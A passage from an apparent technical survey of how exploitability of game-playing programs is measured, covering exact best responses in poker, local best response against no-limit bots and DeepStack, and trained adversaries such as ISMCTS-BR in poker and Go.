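- incorrect: sum over h of [ w(h) × max over a of q(h, a) ]

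The incorrect total is never smaller than the correct one, so the error makes strategies look more exploitable than they are. In effect, it lets the responder see the other player's cards.

The worked example would not reveal this error, because the second player can already infer everything they need from the first player's opening move. Seeing the cards leaves the answer at 1/3. A better test is an equilibrium strategy in which the first player always checks, then calls a bet with the king, folds the jack, and calls with the queen one time in three. If the second player has the jack, betting breaks even on average against the queen and loses 2 chips against the king, while checking loses 1 chip against either. Weighting each deal by its probability of 1/6, both actions total −2/6.

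A second player who could see the cards would bet against the queen and check against the king, for a total of only −1/6. The choices with the other two cards would not change, so the second player's overall winnings would rise by 1/6, from 1/18 to 2/9 of a chip per hand. The faulty program would report an exploitability of 1/6 for a strategy whose true exploitability is zero.

### Four ways to speed up the calculation

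Visiting each state once is practical only in games of moderate size. Johanson and colleagues count 9.17 × 10^17 states in heads-up limit Texas hold'em, which would take ten years to visit at three billion states per second. (A later paper by some of the same researchers counts 3.16 × 10^17.) In 2011, Johanson and colleagues reduced the work to about 76 processor-days through four changes to the procedure that kept the answer exact.

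The standard procedure looks up the fixed player's action probabilities again for each hand the responder might hold, even though they are the same each time because the fixed player can't see the responder's hand. Johanson and colleagues therefore walk a smaller "public tree" that contains only what both players can see, which is the bets and the shared cards. At each point, the program carries forward a list of weights, one for each hand the fixed player might hold, and passes back a list of totals, one for each of the responder's hands. It still picks the best action separately for each of the responder's hands. Hold'em has 1,326 possible two-card hands, so one lookup replaces as many as 1,326. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this change made the calculation about 110 times faster.

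The program can evaluate showdowns faster by sorting the hands by strength. When all five shared cards are on the table, the remaining 47 cards can form 1,081 two-card hands, so comparing each of the responder's hands with each of the fixed player's would take more than a million comparisons. Because the result of a showdown depends only on which hand ranks higher, the program can instead go through the sorted hands in order, keeping running totals of the weights of the fixed player's weaker, equal and stronger hands. These totals need only a small update for each new hand.

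The two players can't hold the same card, so the program has to correct the totals. If the responder holds cards A and B, the program subtracts the total weight of the opposing hands that contain A, then the total weight of those that contain B. This subtracts the hand with both cards twice, so the program adds its weight back once. Once the hands are sorted, the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of hands instead of its square. The program sorts the hands once for each set of shared cards and reuses that order for every betting sequence that ends with those cards. Johanson and colleagues found this method 7.7 times faster than direct comparison.

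**Equivalent suits.** Suits have no rank in poker, so swapping all the hearts and spades doesn't change a situation strategically. The program analyses one version of each situation and multiplies the result by the number of equivalent versions. For example, the first three shared cards can come in 22,100 combinations, but only 1,755 remain after equivalent ones are grouped. Grouping equivalent situations throughout the game makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller. The shortcut is valid only if the strategy under test plays all equivalent versions the same way.

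**Parallel subgames.** Parts of the public tree that start from different betting sequences or different shared cards don't overlap, so separate processors can work on them at the same time. Seven betting sequences lead to the second round, each followed by one of 1,755 sets of shared cards. That makes 12,285 subgames for each seat and 24,570 in total, each taking about 4.5 minutes. Splitting them among 72 processors cuts the running time to just over a day, though the total amount of computation stays the same.

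Johanson and colleagues checked their program against the exploitability of always raising, which a contributor to a poker forum had independently worked out in 2007. The program gave the same figure.

### From measuring poker programs to solving the game

Exact scores let researchers at the University of Alberta measure how much their poker programs had improved. The table, from the 2017 paper by Bowling and colleagues, compares each program's exploitability with its average loss in a million pairs of hands against Cepheus, the researchers' near-perfect program. In each pair, the players swapped seats and replayed the same cards to reduce the effect of luck.

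| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2007 | 275.9 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
| Cepheus 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

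The 2009 program lost less to Cepheus than any earlier program in the table, but it was by far the most exploitable of them all. Its designers had solved their simplified model of poker in separate fragments, which allowed a more detailed model but gave no guarantee about the worst case. CFR-BR used the same simplified model as the 2011 program, but it was trained to minimize exploitability in the full game. Its exploitability was about a third of the 2011 program's, though this difference did not show up in two million hands against Cepheus.

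Bowling and colleagues produced Cepheus in their work solving heads-up limit hold'em, first published in 2015. They used CFR+, a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). In CFR, two strategies play each other repeatedly. For every action at every information set, the program keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better the player would have done by choosing that action, and it shifts towards actions with positive regret. CFR+ resets any negative total to zero, so an action that used to be bad comes back into use as soon as it proves helpful. The computation ran on 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days, about 900 core-years, and completed 1,579 passes through the game.

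The best-response calculation then put the final strategy's exploitability at 0.986 mbb/g, just below their threshold of 1 mbb/g for calling the game essentially solved. The calculation also showed that the average of the strategies from all the passes was more exploitable in this run than the latest strategy, so they discarded the average, even though CFR's usual guarantee applies to it.

The same calculation bounds the value of the game. The dealer's strategy wins at least 87.7 mbb/g against any opponent, so the game is worth at least that much to the dealer. No dealer can win more than 89.7 mbb/g against the strategy for the other seat, so the game can't be worth more than that. The gap of 2 mbb/g is the pair's NashConv, or twice the exploitability of 0.986, allowing for rounding. Bowling and colleagues therefore proved that the dealer has an advantage, and measured it closely, without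 finding an exact equilibrium.

### Scoring neural networks in medium-sized games

Until recently, researchers who trained neural networks to play games with hidden information usually computed exact exploitability only in very small games, most often Leduc hold'em, which has 936 information sets. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) argues that such games are a poor test. A network can visit every situation in Leduc many times and needs to learn precise probabilities for each, whereas in a large game it has to play reasonably in situations it has never seen.

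One publicly released software package computes exact exploitability in five games with between 6 million and 27 million information sets. One is Liar's Dice, with two five-sided dice per player. The other four are two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex, in which the players can't see each other's pieces. In one version, a player who picks an occupied cell chooses again, and in the other, the player loses the turn.

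The software represents each policy as a list that gives, for every sequence of actions the player could take, the probability that the player would choose all of them. If x and y are the two players' lists, the first player's average payoff is xᵀAy, where the matrix A contains the payoffs multiplied by the probabilities of the chance events. Multiplying A by y produces the weighted sums from step 2 of the tree walk, and a pass back up through the first player's information sets then picks the best actions. This representation is about a thousand times more compact than the game tree, but the matrix is still too big to store, so the software generates its entries as needed.

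On a 24-core processor, a best-response calculation took 11 seconds for Liar's Dice, 27 seconds for the tic-tac-toe games and 47 seconds for the Hex games. OpenSpiel's general-purpose routine ran out of memory on all five games, even with 256 gigabytes. On a smaller version of Liar's Dice, the first program took 0.45 seconds and OpenSpiel's took 527 seconds. Rudolph and colleagues report that their exploitability calculation takes under two minutes on ordinary hardware.

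They used the software to test a widespread belief about training. Policy-gradient methods make a network more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected. When two such networks train against each other in a game with hidden information, their strategies can cycle without ever approaching an equilibrium. Researchers had therefore developed more specialised methods, many of them based on algorithms that provably find equilibria in small games. Rudolph and colleagues compared three policy-gradient methods (the popular PPO, PPG and MMD) with four specialised ones (NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD). For each method and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings, then trained the best five again from ten new random starting points, for a total of 7,000 training runs.

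None of the specialised methods did better than the policy-gradient methods. NFSP and R-NaD came close or matched them in a few cases, while ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. The entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly training rewards a network for keeping its choices random, may explain why earlier studies had found policy gradients so weak. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas PPO's defaults in popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01.

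Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge limits to their evidence. Four of the five games are similar, they tested only one version of each specialised method, and they stopped training at 10 million steps, when exploitability was probably still falling. They say they have not established that policy-gradient methods are better in general.

Later researchers have used exact scores to look for smaller improvements. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, point out that PPO estimates an action's value partly from what happens afterwards, including the players' later random choices. In a game where good play is random, this adds noise that never goes away. Their method averages over the possible later actions instead of using only the ones that occurred. In three medium-sized games, its exploitability was more than 15% lower than that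 of four policy-gradient methods, including MMD. In no-limit hold'em, they could not compute an exact score, so they reported only that it won 33 ± 19 mbb/g against the program Slumbot.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* uses exact best responses to test algorithms written by language models. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) adds long games in which rewards are hard to find, on the grounds that existing exact benchmarks hardly test exploration.

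### Common mistakes

An exact calculation gives the wrong answer if it is run on the wrong game or policy. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) describes a protocol for avoiding this. The paper's program learns a model of a game from experience, then trains its policy largely on games that the model generates.

**Scoring against the model instead of the true game.** Holeček and Lisý compute every exact score in the true game, with every chance outcome and its true probability. In Leduc hold'em, their learned model sometimes dealt both players the same card even after they had tuned the settings, so a best response computed in the model would have been exact only for a game with the wrong deck. The same rule applies to hand-designed simplified models. Johanson and colleagues found that a strategy's exploitability in full hold'em could slowly rise while its exploitability in the simplified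 training game was still falling. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) also computes exploitability in the original game, after solving a game in which a neural network has merged similar situations.

Holeček and Lisý extract the network's policy by going through every information set in the true game, feeding the network the observations and actions that lead there, and recording its action probabilities after ruling out illegal moves. The extracted policy must match the one used in play. If the player normally samples its actions from these probabilities, recording only the most likely action would turn a good mixed strategy into a predictable one.

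Averages are another source of error. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *NashPG* that many training methods approach an equilibrium only on average, and that extracting this average from a set of neural networks isn't simple. The correct average picks one of the past policies at random before each game and follows it to the end. Suppose that, with the queen in Kuhn poker, one past policy always checks and then calls a bet, while another always bets but would fold if it ever checked and faced a bet. Only the first policy ever checks, so after a check and a bet the correct average always calls. Averaging the two policies' probabilities at that information set would give a calling probability of only one half. The program has to weight each policy's probabilities by how likely that policy's own actions are to lead to the information set.

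To calculate a strategy's exploitability in one seat, the tester adds the game's value to the fixed player to the best response's winnings. This accounts for any advantage from the order of play. In the version of 3×3 Dark Hex where a player who picks an occupied cell chooses again, the first player can force a win, so a best response from the first seat wins every game, even against a perfect opponent. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, the game's value to the second player is −1. The second player's exploitability is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 under any policy, and only the first player's policy can be exploitable.

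In games with simultaneous moves, the program must hide from the other player whichever choice it processes first, as Holeček and Lisý's protocol does. If the responder could see that choice in rock-paper-scissors, it would win every round, and uniformly random play would appear to have an exploitability of 1.

Scoring a uniformly random policy in Kuhn poker is a simple way to catch several of these errors. A best response to it wins 1/2 of a chip per hand from the first seat and 5/12 from the second, which averages to 11/24, or about 0.4583. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of games for testing learning algorithms, reports the same figure, along with 2.3736 for Leduc. A program that lets the responder see the hidden card gives 0.5 in Kuhn poker, and one that adds the two seats without halving gives 0.9167. The test is useful even with published software. Rudolph and colleagues define exploitability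 as the average over the two seats, but the formula in their description of the software gives the sum.

An exact score requires the policy's probabilities at every information set. PsOpti4, the Alberta group's 2003 poker program, took so long to choose each action that Bowling and colleagues could not practically compute its exploitability, though they could for its faster successors. Holeček and Lisý could not compute exact scores for Battleship on a 5×5 board or a 13-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, so they trained attackers against the policies instead.

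## Estimating exploitability by limited search

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is too large for an exact best-response calculation. For limit hold'em, which has about 10^14 decision points, the exact calculation took 76 processor-days. The rules of limit hold'em fix the size of every bet, so a player never has more than three options. In the no-limit game, a player can bet any whole number of chips from a minimum up to everything they have left. The Annual Computer Poker Competition starts each hand with 20,000 chips per player and a big blind of 100, so a single decision can offer thousands of options, and the game has more than 10^160 decision points.

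A tester can still get a lower bound on exploitability from the average winnings of even a crude attack, because no attack that follows the rules can win more on average than a best response. The tester can play many sample hands and choose the attacker's actions only in the situations that come up, without working out the attacker's whole strategy.

### How local best response works

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a simple attack of this kind, called local best response. As in an exact calculation, the attacker knows the victim's strategy but not its cards. At each decision, it takes four steps:

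1. **Update the probability of each hidden hand.** At the start, the victim is equally likely to hold any pair of cards that the attacker doesn't hold. After each action by the victim, the attacker multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the victim would take that action with it, then rescales the results to add up to one. This is Bayes' rule.
2. **Value a check or call.** The attacker goes through every way of dealing the remaining shared cards to find its probability w of winning at showdown. If the pot is P and the attacker owes c to stay in, the value is wP − (1 − w)c. Folding is worth 0, because the chips already in the pot no longer belong to either player.
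3. **Value each permitted bet.** The attacker works out the probability f that the victim would fold, and its own probability w′ of winning against the hands that would stay in. A bet of b on top of the amount owed is worth fP + (1 − f)[w′(P + b) − (1 − w′)(c + b)].
4. **Choose the action with the highest value**, or fold if no other action has a positive value.

The formulas assume that neither player bets again after this action, and that the victim never raises in reply. If more betting follows, the attacker repeats the four steps at its next turn. These assumptions can lead the attacker to make bad choices, but they can't inflate the score, because the score is the number of chips the attacker actually wins.

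For example, suppose all the shared cards are on the table, the pot is 100 and the victim acts first. The attacker beats a quarter of the hands the victim might hold and loses to the rest. The victim always checks its losing hands but checks its winning hands only half the time. After a check, the losing hands have a weight of 0.25 and the winning hands 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, which rescale to 40% and 60%. If the attacker also checks, it wins the pot 40% of the time, so checking is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40.

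Now suppose that the victim would respond to a bet of 100 by folding three quarters of its losing hands and half of its winning ones. It would then fold 60% of the time, and the attacker would win 25% of the showdowns after a call. The bet is worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 200 − 0.75 × 100) = 60 − 10 = 50

so the attacker bets. If the victim folded only half the time and the attacker still won 25% of the showdowns, the bet would be worth 50 − 12.5 = 37.5, and the attacker would check. The bet loses an average of 25 chips when the victim calls, so it is better than checking only if the victim folds more than 52% of the time.

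Most of the computing time goes into working out what the victim would do with each possible hand after each possible bet. With n bet sizes, playing one hand can take up to 1,326n + 1 times as long as in an ordinary match. Some programs compute their probabilities for all hands at once, which cuts this to about n + 1 times. In Lisý and Bowling's experiments, a batch of 1,000 hands took less than half an hour when the attacker could only fold or call, and up to eight hours when it considered 56 bet sizes.

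### Results on competition programs

Lisý and Bowling tested Hyperborean 2013 and 2014, from the University of Alberta, and Slumbot and Act1, which finished second and third in the 2016 competition. All four programs used the standard design of the time. Their developers made a much smaller model of the game by grouping similar hands and allowing only a few bet sizes, then computed a near-equilibrium strategy for that model. During play, each program looks up its hand's group and treats an unfamiliar bet as the most similar one in the model.

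The table gives the attacker's winnings in mbb/g, with 95% confidence intervals. When the attacker could use its options only in the last two of the four betting rounds, it checked or called in the first two. The 56 bet sizes range from a twentieth of the pot to about 95 times the pot, plus a bet of all the remaining chips ("all in").

| Attacker's options | Rounds | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
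|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | All | 1,048 ± 68 | 721 ± 56 | 522 ± 50 | 407 ± 47 |
| Fold or call | Last two | 1,006 ± 76 | 608 ± 61 | 496 ± 55 | not tested |
| Fold, call, bet the pot or go all in | Last two | 4,040 ± 147 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,020 ± 115 | 2,597 ± 140 |
| The bet sizes in the program's own model | Last two | 4,743 ± 163 | 4,789 ± 156 | not tested | not tested |
| Fold, call or 56 bet sizes | All | 619 ± 117 | 574 ± 125 | 763 ± 84 | 2,429 ± 134 |
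| Fold, call or 56 bet sizes | Last two | 5,062 ± 152 | 4,675 ± 152 | 3,763 ± 104 | 3,302 ± 122 |

Under the most damaging settings, every program lost more than 3,000 mbb/g, over four times what it would have lost by folding every hand. Yet every match among the top three programs of 2016 had a margin of less than 24 mbb/g. The winner, Baby Tartanian8, is missing from the table because its developers could not support the test before the paper's deadline.

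Most of the losses come from grouping hands. A program that puts two hands in the same group has to play them the same way, even when one is much stronger in the current situation, while the attacker bases its play on its exact hand. Unfamiliar bets can't explain the losses in the third row, because these programs' models nearly always include bets of the pot and all in. Giving the attacker bet sizes outside the program's model raised its winnings against Hyperborean 2013 by about 300 mbb/g but did not raise them against Hyperborean 2014. Another program, which grouped no hands but whose model included very few bet sizes, had the opposite weakness, which a later section covers.

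### Why the settings matter so much

The estimate for Slumbot ranges from 496 to 4,020 mbb/g, depending on which bets the attacker may make and when. Each figure is a lower bound on Slumbot's exploitability, so the highest is the most informative, and a tester should try several settings. The highest of several noisy results tends to be slightly too high, but here the differences between settings are far larger than the sampling error.

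This attacker often wins less when it has more options, whereas a true best response would never do worse because it could ignore the extra ones. Against Hyperborean 2013, the attacker won 1,048 mbb/g when it could only fold or call, but 619 when it could also choose among 56 bet sizes in every round. Timbers and colleagues cite this pattern as a weakness of the method.

The search settings can even reverse the order of two programs. Act1 loses more than three times as much as Slumbot when the search considers 56 bet sizes in every round, but less than Slumbot when it considers them only in the last two rounds. Lisý and Bowling describe Act1 as the least exploitable program in their experiments, although Slumbot had beaten it in the competition. But Act1 could still be more exploitable than Slumbot, because the figures of 3,302 for Act1 and 4,020 for Slumbot are only lower bounds.

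### Betting too early

The attacker often does better when it has to wait before betting, because it takes any immediate profit and ignores later gains. A large early bet may make the victim fold before the victim has put much money into the pot. If the victim calls, the attacker has committed its chips before seeing the remaining cards.

An opponent who always calls shows how much this can cost. The best response is to wait until all the cards are on the table, then go all in with any hand that has a better than even chance of winning. This happens in half the hands, and the attacker wins three quarters of these bets. With 200 big blinds at stake, the average profit is

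0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand

Local best response goes all in as soon as its winning chance exceeds one half, even in the first round, and wins only 34 big blinds per hand. It wins 49 if it has to wait until the third round, and the full 50 if it has to wait until the last.

The assumption that nobody bets again also makes the estimate depend on the victim's style of play. Timbers and colleagues compared local best response with the exact result for simple strategies in hold'em. Against a player who always calls, the assumption about the victim is correct, and the attacker won 2,310 of a possible 2,330 mbb/g. Against a player who acts at random, it won only 5,690 of a possible 8,800, because exploiting random play requires planning several actions ahead. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning won 8,710. These figures are sums over the two seats, so they are twice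 the average per hand. (The paper's text calls the game no-limit, but the figures are for limit hold'em: the total for always calling is twice the 1,163 mbb/g that Johanson and colleagues calculated for that game.)

### A null result against DeepStack

In *DeepStack* (2017), Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues introduced a program that solves a small part of the game ahead at each decision, starting from the actual cards and bets, instead of solving a simplified game in advance. It uses a neural network to estimate the value of what comes later. In a test against 33 professional players, DeepStack won by an average of 486 mbb/g over 44,852 hands, after an adjustment for luck.

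Local best response lost to DeepStack under all four settings that the researchers tried:

| Attacker's options | Attacker's result (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Fold or call in every round | −428 ± 87 |
| Fold, call, bet the pot or go all in, in the last two rounds | −383 ± 219 |
| 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds | −775 ± 255 |
| 56 bet sizes in the second round only | −602 ± 214 |

The last setting targeted the round in which DeepStack relies most on its neural network. The attacker still lost when DeepStack considered a different set of bets.

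Moravčík and colleagues say the results could mean either that DeepStack is much less exploitable than the earlier programs or that finding its weaknesses takes a more sophisticated search. In *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), Schmid, one of DeepStack's developers, takes them to suggest that DeepStack is much harder to exploit and closer to optimal play.

The results show that DeepStack lacks the large, easily found errors that made the earlier programs lose thousands of mbb/g, but they set no upper limit on its exploitability. Exploitability is never negative, so a losing attack doesn't improve on the known lower bound of zero. A best response at least breaks even against any program when the players alternate seats, so the attacker, which lost 383 mbb/g, played at least that much worse than a best response.

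Lisý and Bowling had already found a case where local best response lost to a program known to be exploitable. They tested the program that doesn't group hands in a game with smaller stacks, and allowed the attacker only the bet sizes in the program's own model. A full best response using those bets won 90 mbb/g, while local best response lost 536 mbb/g.

Moravčík and colleagues prove that DeepStack's exploitability falls as its network's estimates improve and as the program spends more computation on each decision. But the proof doesn't apply to the version that played the professionals, which considered only a few bet sizes to keep its decisions fast.

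### What later evaluations added

Later researchers have obtained similar null results. In *OpenHoldem* (2020), Li, Xu and colleagues recommend estimating exploitability with both local best response and an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. For their own program, which learned by playing against earlier versions of itself, they report results only for local best response, which lost more than 335 mbb/g over 40,000 hands. They acknowledge that this does not prove the program flawless, but still say its exploitability is low, which a failed attack can't establish.

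In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) trained a network that can bet any amount instead of choosing from a fixed list. Local best response lost 1,623 ± 159 mbb/g against it, more than twice what it would have lost by folding every hand. Such a large loss mainly shows how badly the attack played. It doesn't mean that the network is less exploitable than DeepStack, which beat the attack by less. In 900,000 hands against an updated version of Slumbot, the network won 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/g, so neither was clearly better.

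Other evaluations use matches against a strong opponent. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) lets researchers test programs against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb/g. The benchmark uses AIVAT, a statistical method that removes much of the luck from poker results without biasing them, so it needs only about a tenth as many hands. AIVAT can also reduce the noise in a local best response test, but it doesn't strengthen the attack.

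Provost and colleagues point out that their benchmark detects only some kinds of mistake. GTO Wizard AI plays close to an equilibrium and doesn't adjust to its opponents. It therefore profits from actions that are bad against perfect play, but gains nothing when an opponent chooses reasonable actions with the wrong probabilities. They suspect that the language models they tested are highly exploitable because the models randomise too little, but the match results can't confirm this.

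*PokaiTrainer* (2026) also adapts the method to a program for competitive Pokémon battles, in which both players choose their moves at the same time. At each decision, the attacker receives the program's strategy and picks the best reply according to a fixed evaluation of the position. One version, which chose its moves with a search method called decoupled UCT, was about even with a set of fixed opponents but lost to this attacker. It did worst when it chose moves in proportion to how often the search had tried them. The search had spread its trials across many moves that a best response could punish, so randomising among them made the program easier to exploit.

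*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* improves the attack by looking further ahead. Its method searches part of the game with the victim's known strategy held fixed. Beyond that part, it uses values estimated as if both players followed an equilibrium, instead of assuming that nobody bets again. As play continues, it searches the next part in the same way. In poker, this attacker won more than local best response, and it won more from Slumbot than an attacker trained by reinforcement learning did. It may still miss large weaknesses, because the estimated values ignore any mistakes the victim would make beyond the searched part.

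## Training an adversary against a fixed policy

Local best response relies on a poker-specific estimate of what each bet is worth. A tester can instead train an adversary, which plays the victim many times and learns which positions are good and how to reach them. This works in almost any game a computer can simulate, and it can find attacks that take many moves to set up. As with local best response, the result is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

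### The procedure

The tester first freezes the victim so that it stops learning. The victim should keep its search time and randomness from normal play, because changing either one produces a different policy. The frozen victim is then part of the adversary's environment, so the tester can train the adversary with any reinforcement learning method (one that learns by trial and error from rewards).

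The tester also decides how much access the adversary gets. With the least access, the adversary only plays games and sees the victim's moves. With more, it can look up the victim's action probabilities in any situation and plan ahead using a copy of the victim. The definition of exploitability allows all of this, but the adversary must not share the victim's random number generator, because that would reveal the victim's random choices in advance.

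The reward used in training can differ from the score that the tester reports. In experiments with the fighting game Street Fighter II, Ding's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), found that programs learned poorly when the only reward came at the end of a round. Ding therefore rewarded them for dealing damage and penalised them for taking it, but measured exploitability by win rate.

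An adversary that never wins has little to learn from. The tester can start by training it against a weakened victim, such as one with less time to search, and then increase the victim's strength in stages.

Finally, the tester freezes the adversary too and plays new games to measure the result. Reusing the games used to select the adversary would inflate the score. Suppose a tester saves 20 versions of an adversary during training and tries each in 100 games. If every version has a true win rate of 50%, the one with the best record will still have won about 59% of its games on average. In new games against the victim, that version would win about 50%.

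### How ISMCTS-BR works

Timbers and colleagues developed ISMCTS-BR, published in its current form in 2022. It adapts the approach of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. AlphaZero uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then searches ahead to improve on the suggestions. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, whereas the ISMCTS-BR adversary learns by playing against the frozen victim.

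Before each of its moves, the adversary runs many simulations of how the game might continue:

1. It draws a complete game state, including the victim's hidden cards, from all those consistent with what it has seen. The probabilities come from Bayes' rule and the victim's known policy, as in local best response.
2. It plays forward from that state. On its own turns, it favours moves that have done well in earlier simulations, that its network recommends or that it has rarely tried. On the victim's turns, it follows the victim's policy.
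3. When it reaches a situation that is not yet in its search tree, it adds the situation and takes the network's estimate of the final result. If the game ends first, it uses the actual result.
4. It updates the average result of each move along the way.

After the last simulation, the adversary chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one. When the game is over, training adjusts the network so that its estimates are closer to the actual result and its suggestions are closer to the moves the search tried most.

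Earlier versions of this search did not use the exact probabilities in the first step, so they could settle on the wrong reply even with unlimited simulations. Suppose that in Kuhn poker the victim plays first and bets only with the king, and the adversary holds the queen and faces a bet. If the adversary sampled the victim's card from the two remaining cards with equal probability, calling would seem to win 2 chips half the time and lose 2 the other half, for an average of 0. Folding loses 1 chip, so the adversary would call. But the victim always has the king when it bets, so calling always loses 2 chips and the adversary should fold.

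The search keeps averages for each information set rather than each complete state, so the adversary can't plan as if it could see the victim's cards.

Some victims are too slow for the adversary to query in every simulation, and others reveal only their moves. In either case, the tester can train a second network to imitate the victim and use that in the search. A poor imitation weakens the attack, but the result is still a valid lower bound on exploitability because the adversary's score comes from games against the real victim.

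The method works only if the adversary can list every possible hidden state, which is easy for the 1,326 hands in hold'em but impossible in games with much more hidden information. Training also takes a lot of computation. Each experiment used about 128 of Google's TPU v4 chips to play games and four older TPUs to train the network. In the 2020 version of the paper, the attack took 150 seconds even in tiny Leduc hold'em, compared with 30 microseconds for an exact best response, so training an adversary makes sense only when an exact calculation is infeasible.

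### Checks against victims of known exploitability

Timbers and colleagues first tested the method on simple poker strategies, for which they knew or could bound the best possible result. The table gives the adversary's winnings as a percentage of that result. The no-limit game allowed only folding, calling, betting the pot and going all in.

| Victim | Leduc hold'em | Limit hold'em | No-limit hold'em |
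|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always raises | 99% | 89% | 77% |
| Calls or raises with equal probability | 100% | 94% | 95% |
| Always calls | 99% | 97% | 99% |

The no-limit percentages for every player except the one who always folds may be too low, because they are based on a best response winning 50 big blinds per hand, which is only an upper limit for some of these victims.

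These victims act the same way whatever cards they hold, so they are a limited test. Timbers and colleagues therefore also attacked approximate equilibrium strategies in three small versions of the bidding game Goofspiel and four of the pursuit game Scotland Yard. They computed these strategies with only ten iterations of CFR+ so that some weaknesses remained. The adversary won between 94.9% and 99.9% of what a best response would have won.

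Even against the simplest victims, the results depended on how the researchers set up the attack. In limit hold'em, the adversary in the 2020 version of the paper won 99% of the possible amount from a player who acts at random, but only 69% from one who always calls. In the 2022 version, it won 90% from the random player and 97% from the one who always calls. A tester with only the older set-up could have underestimated the always-calling player's loss by almost a third.

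The gap was larger against a strong program. The adversary won 1,259 mbb/g from a reproduction of Slumbot, which Timbers and colleagues built with data files and advice from Slumbot's author. Local best response had won at most 763 mbb/g from the original Slumbot when it could use its options in every round, but it won 4,020 when it had to check or call in the first two rounds. If the reproduction is faithful, the trained adversary found less than a third of the losses that local best response found with much less computation and one hand-written restriction. The trained adversary was not given that restriction and did not learn an equally profitable way to play.

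### Go and the effect of a curriculum

Timbers and colleagues attacked two Go programs that they had trained in the style of AlphaZero. The network in one, labelled MSE, learned to evaluate positions by predicting the final result of the game. The network in the other, TD25, learned partly from its own predictions 25 moves later. Both programs ran 800 simulations before each move. Running that search inside the adversary's own search would have been too slow, so the adversary predicted its victim's moves from the victim's network alone.

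TD25 was the stronger player, and MSE won only 23.25% of the games between them. But the adversary won about 40% of its games against TD25 and only about 20% against MSE. Timbers and colleagues conclude that MSE is less exploitable, and that a developer who compared the two only by having them play each other would have missed this.

But those win rates are weak evidence of exploitability. If the players alternate colours and there are no draws, a best response wins at least half its games, so a win rate of 20% or 40% does not prove that the victim is exploitable. The comparison shows only that this adversary, with this amount of training, did better against TD25.

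The researchers then trained the adversary on a curriculum of increasingly strong victims. The first used one simulation per move. After training against it, the adversary kept its network and continued training against victims that used 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally the full 800. This time it won around 90% of its games, which puts exploitability at about 40 percentage points or more.

The victims played the same way as before, so the whole increase came from better training of the adversary. A trained adversary's win rate depends on both the adversary and the victim. If adversaries win more often against one victim than another, that victim may be more vulnerable, or the training may have worked better against it. Likewise, a lower win rate after a developer changes a program does not necessarily mean the program is safer, because the adversary's training run may have been less successful.

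An adversary's games can show what kind of weakness it has found. In the 2020 version, Timbers and colleagues examined how their adversary beat an earlier Go program. The adversary played until the board was almost full, then both players passed, ending the game. The victim's network had predicted a win, but the computer's scoring rules gave the game to the adversary. Human players would have removed the adversary's dead stones and counted a win for the victim. The network badly misjudged such positions, probably because it had seen them only early in its training. Giving the victim more time to search made the exploit slower to find but did not remove it. Later attacks on KataGo, another Go program, also raised questions about scoring.

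### How hard the weakness is to find

Plotting the adversary's winnings against the amount of training shows how much effort the attack took, which a final win rate doesn't. If the curve rises at once, the weakness is easy to find, at least for this adversary. A long flat stretch means the adversary had to learn something before it could exploit the policy.

Timbers and colleagues compared two Leduc hold'em strategies that have almost the same exploitability when it is calculated exactly. One always folds and loses 1 chip per hand to a best response. The other, a rough equilibrium strategy from seven passes of CFR+, loses 1.01. The adversary's learning curve showed that the rough equilibrium strategy was harder to exploit. To beat a player who always folds, the adversary only has to learn to bet. The rough equilibrium strategy's errors vary with the cards and the betting, so the adversary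 has to learn many separate responses.

To compare victims, the tester can fix a performance level in advance, such as breaking even or winning 80% of games, and count the training games the adversary needs to reach it. The count should include every stage of a curriculum and every failed run. Otherwise, a victim could look easy to exploit only because most of the training games were left out.

This measure also depends on the adversary. A learning algorithm that starts with random moves may need millions of games to find a tactic that a person would try in the first few minutes. In Ding's experiments, human testers could beat the trained fighting-game policies fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as holding a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moment. An adversary's slow learning is therefore poor evidence that human opponents will fail to find a weakness.

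### Judging a failed attack

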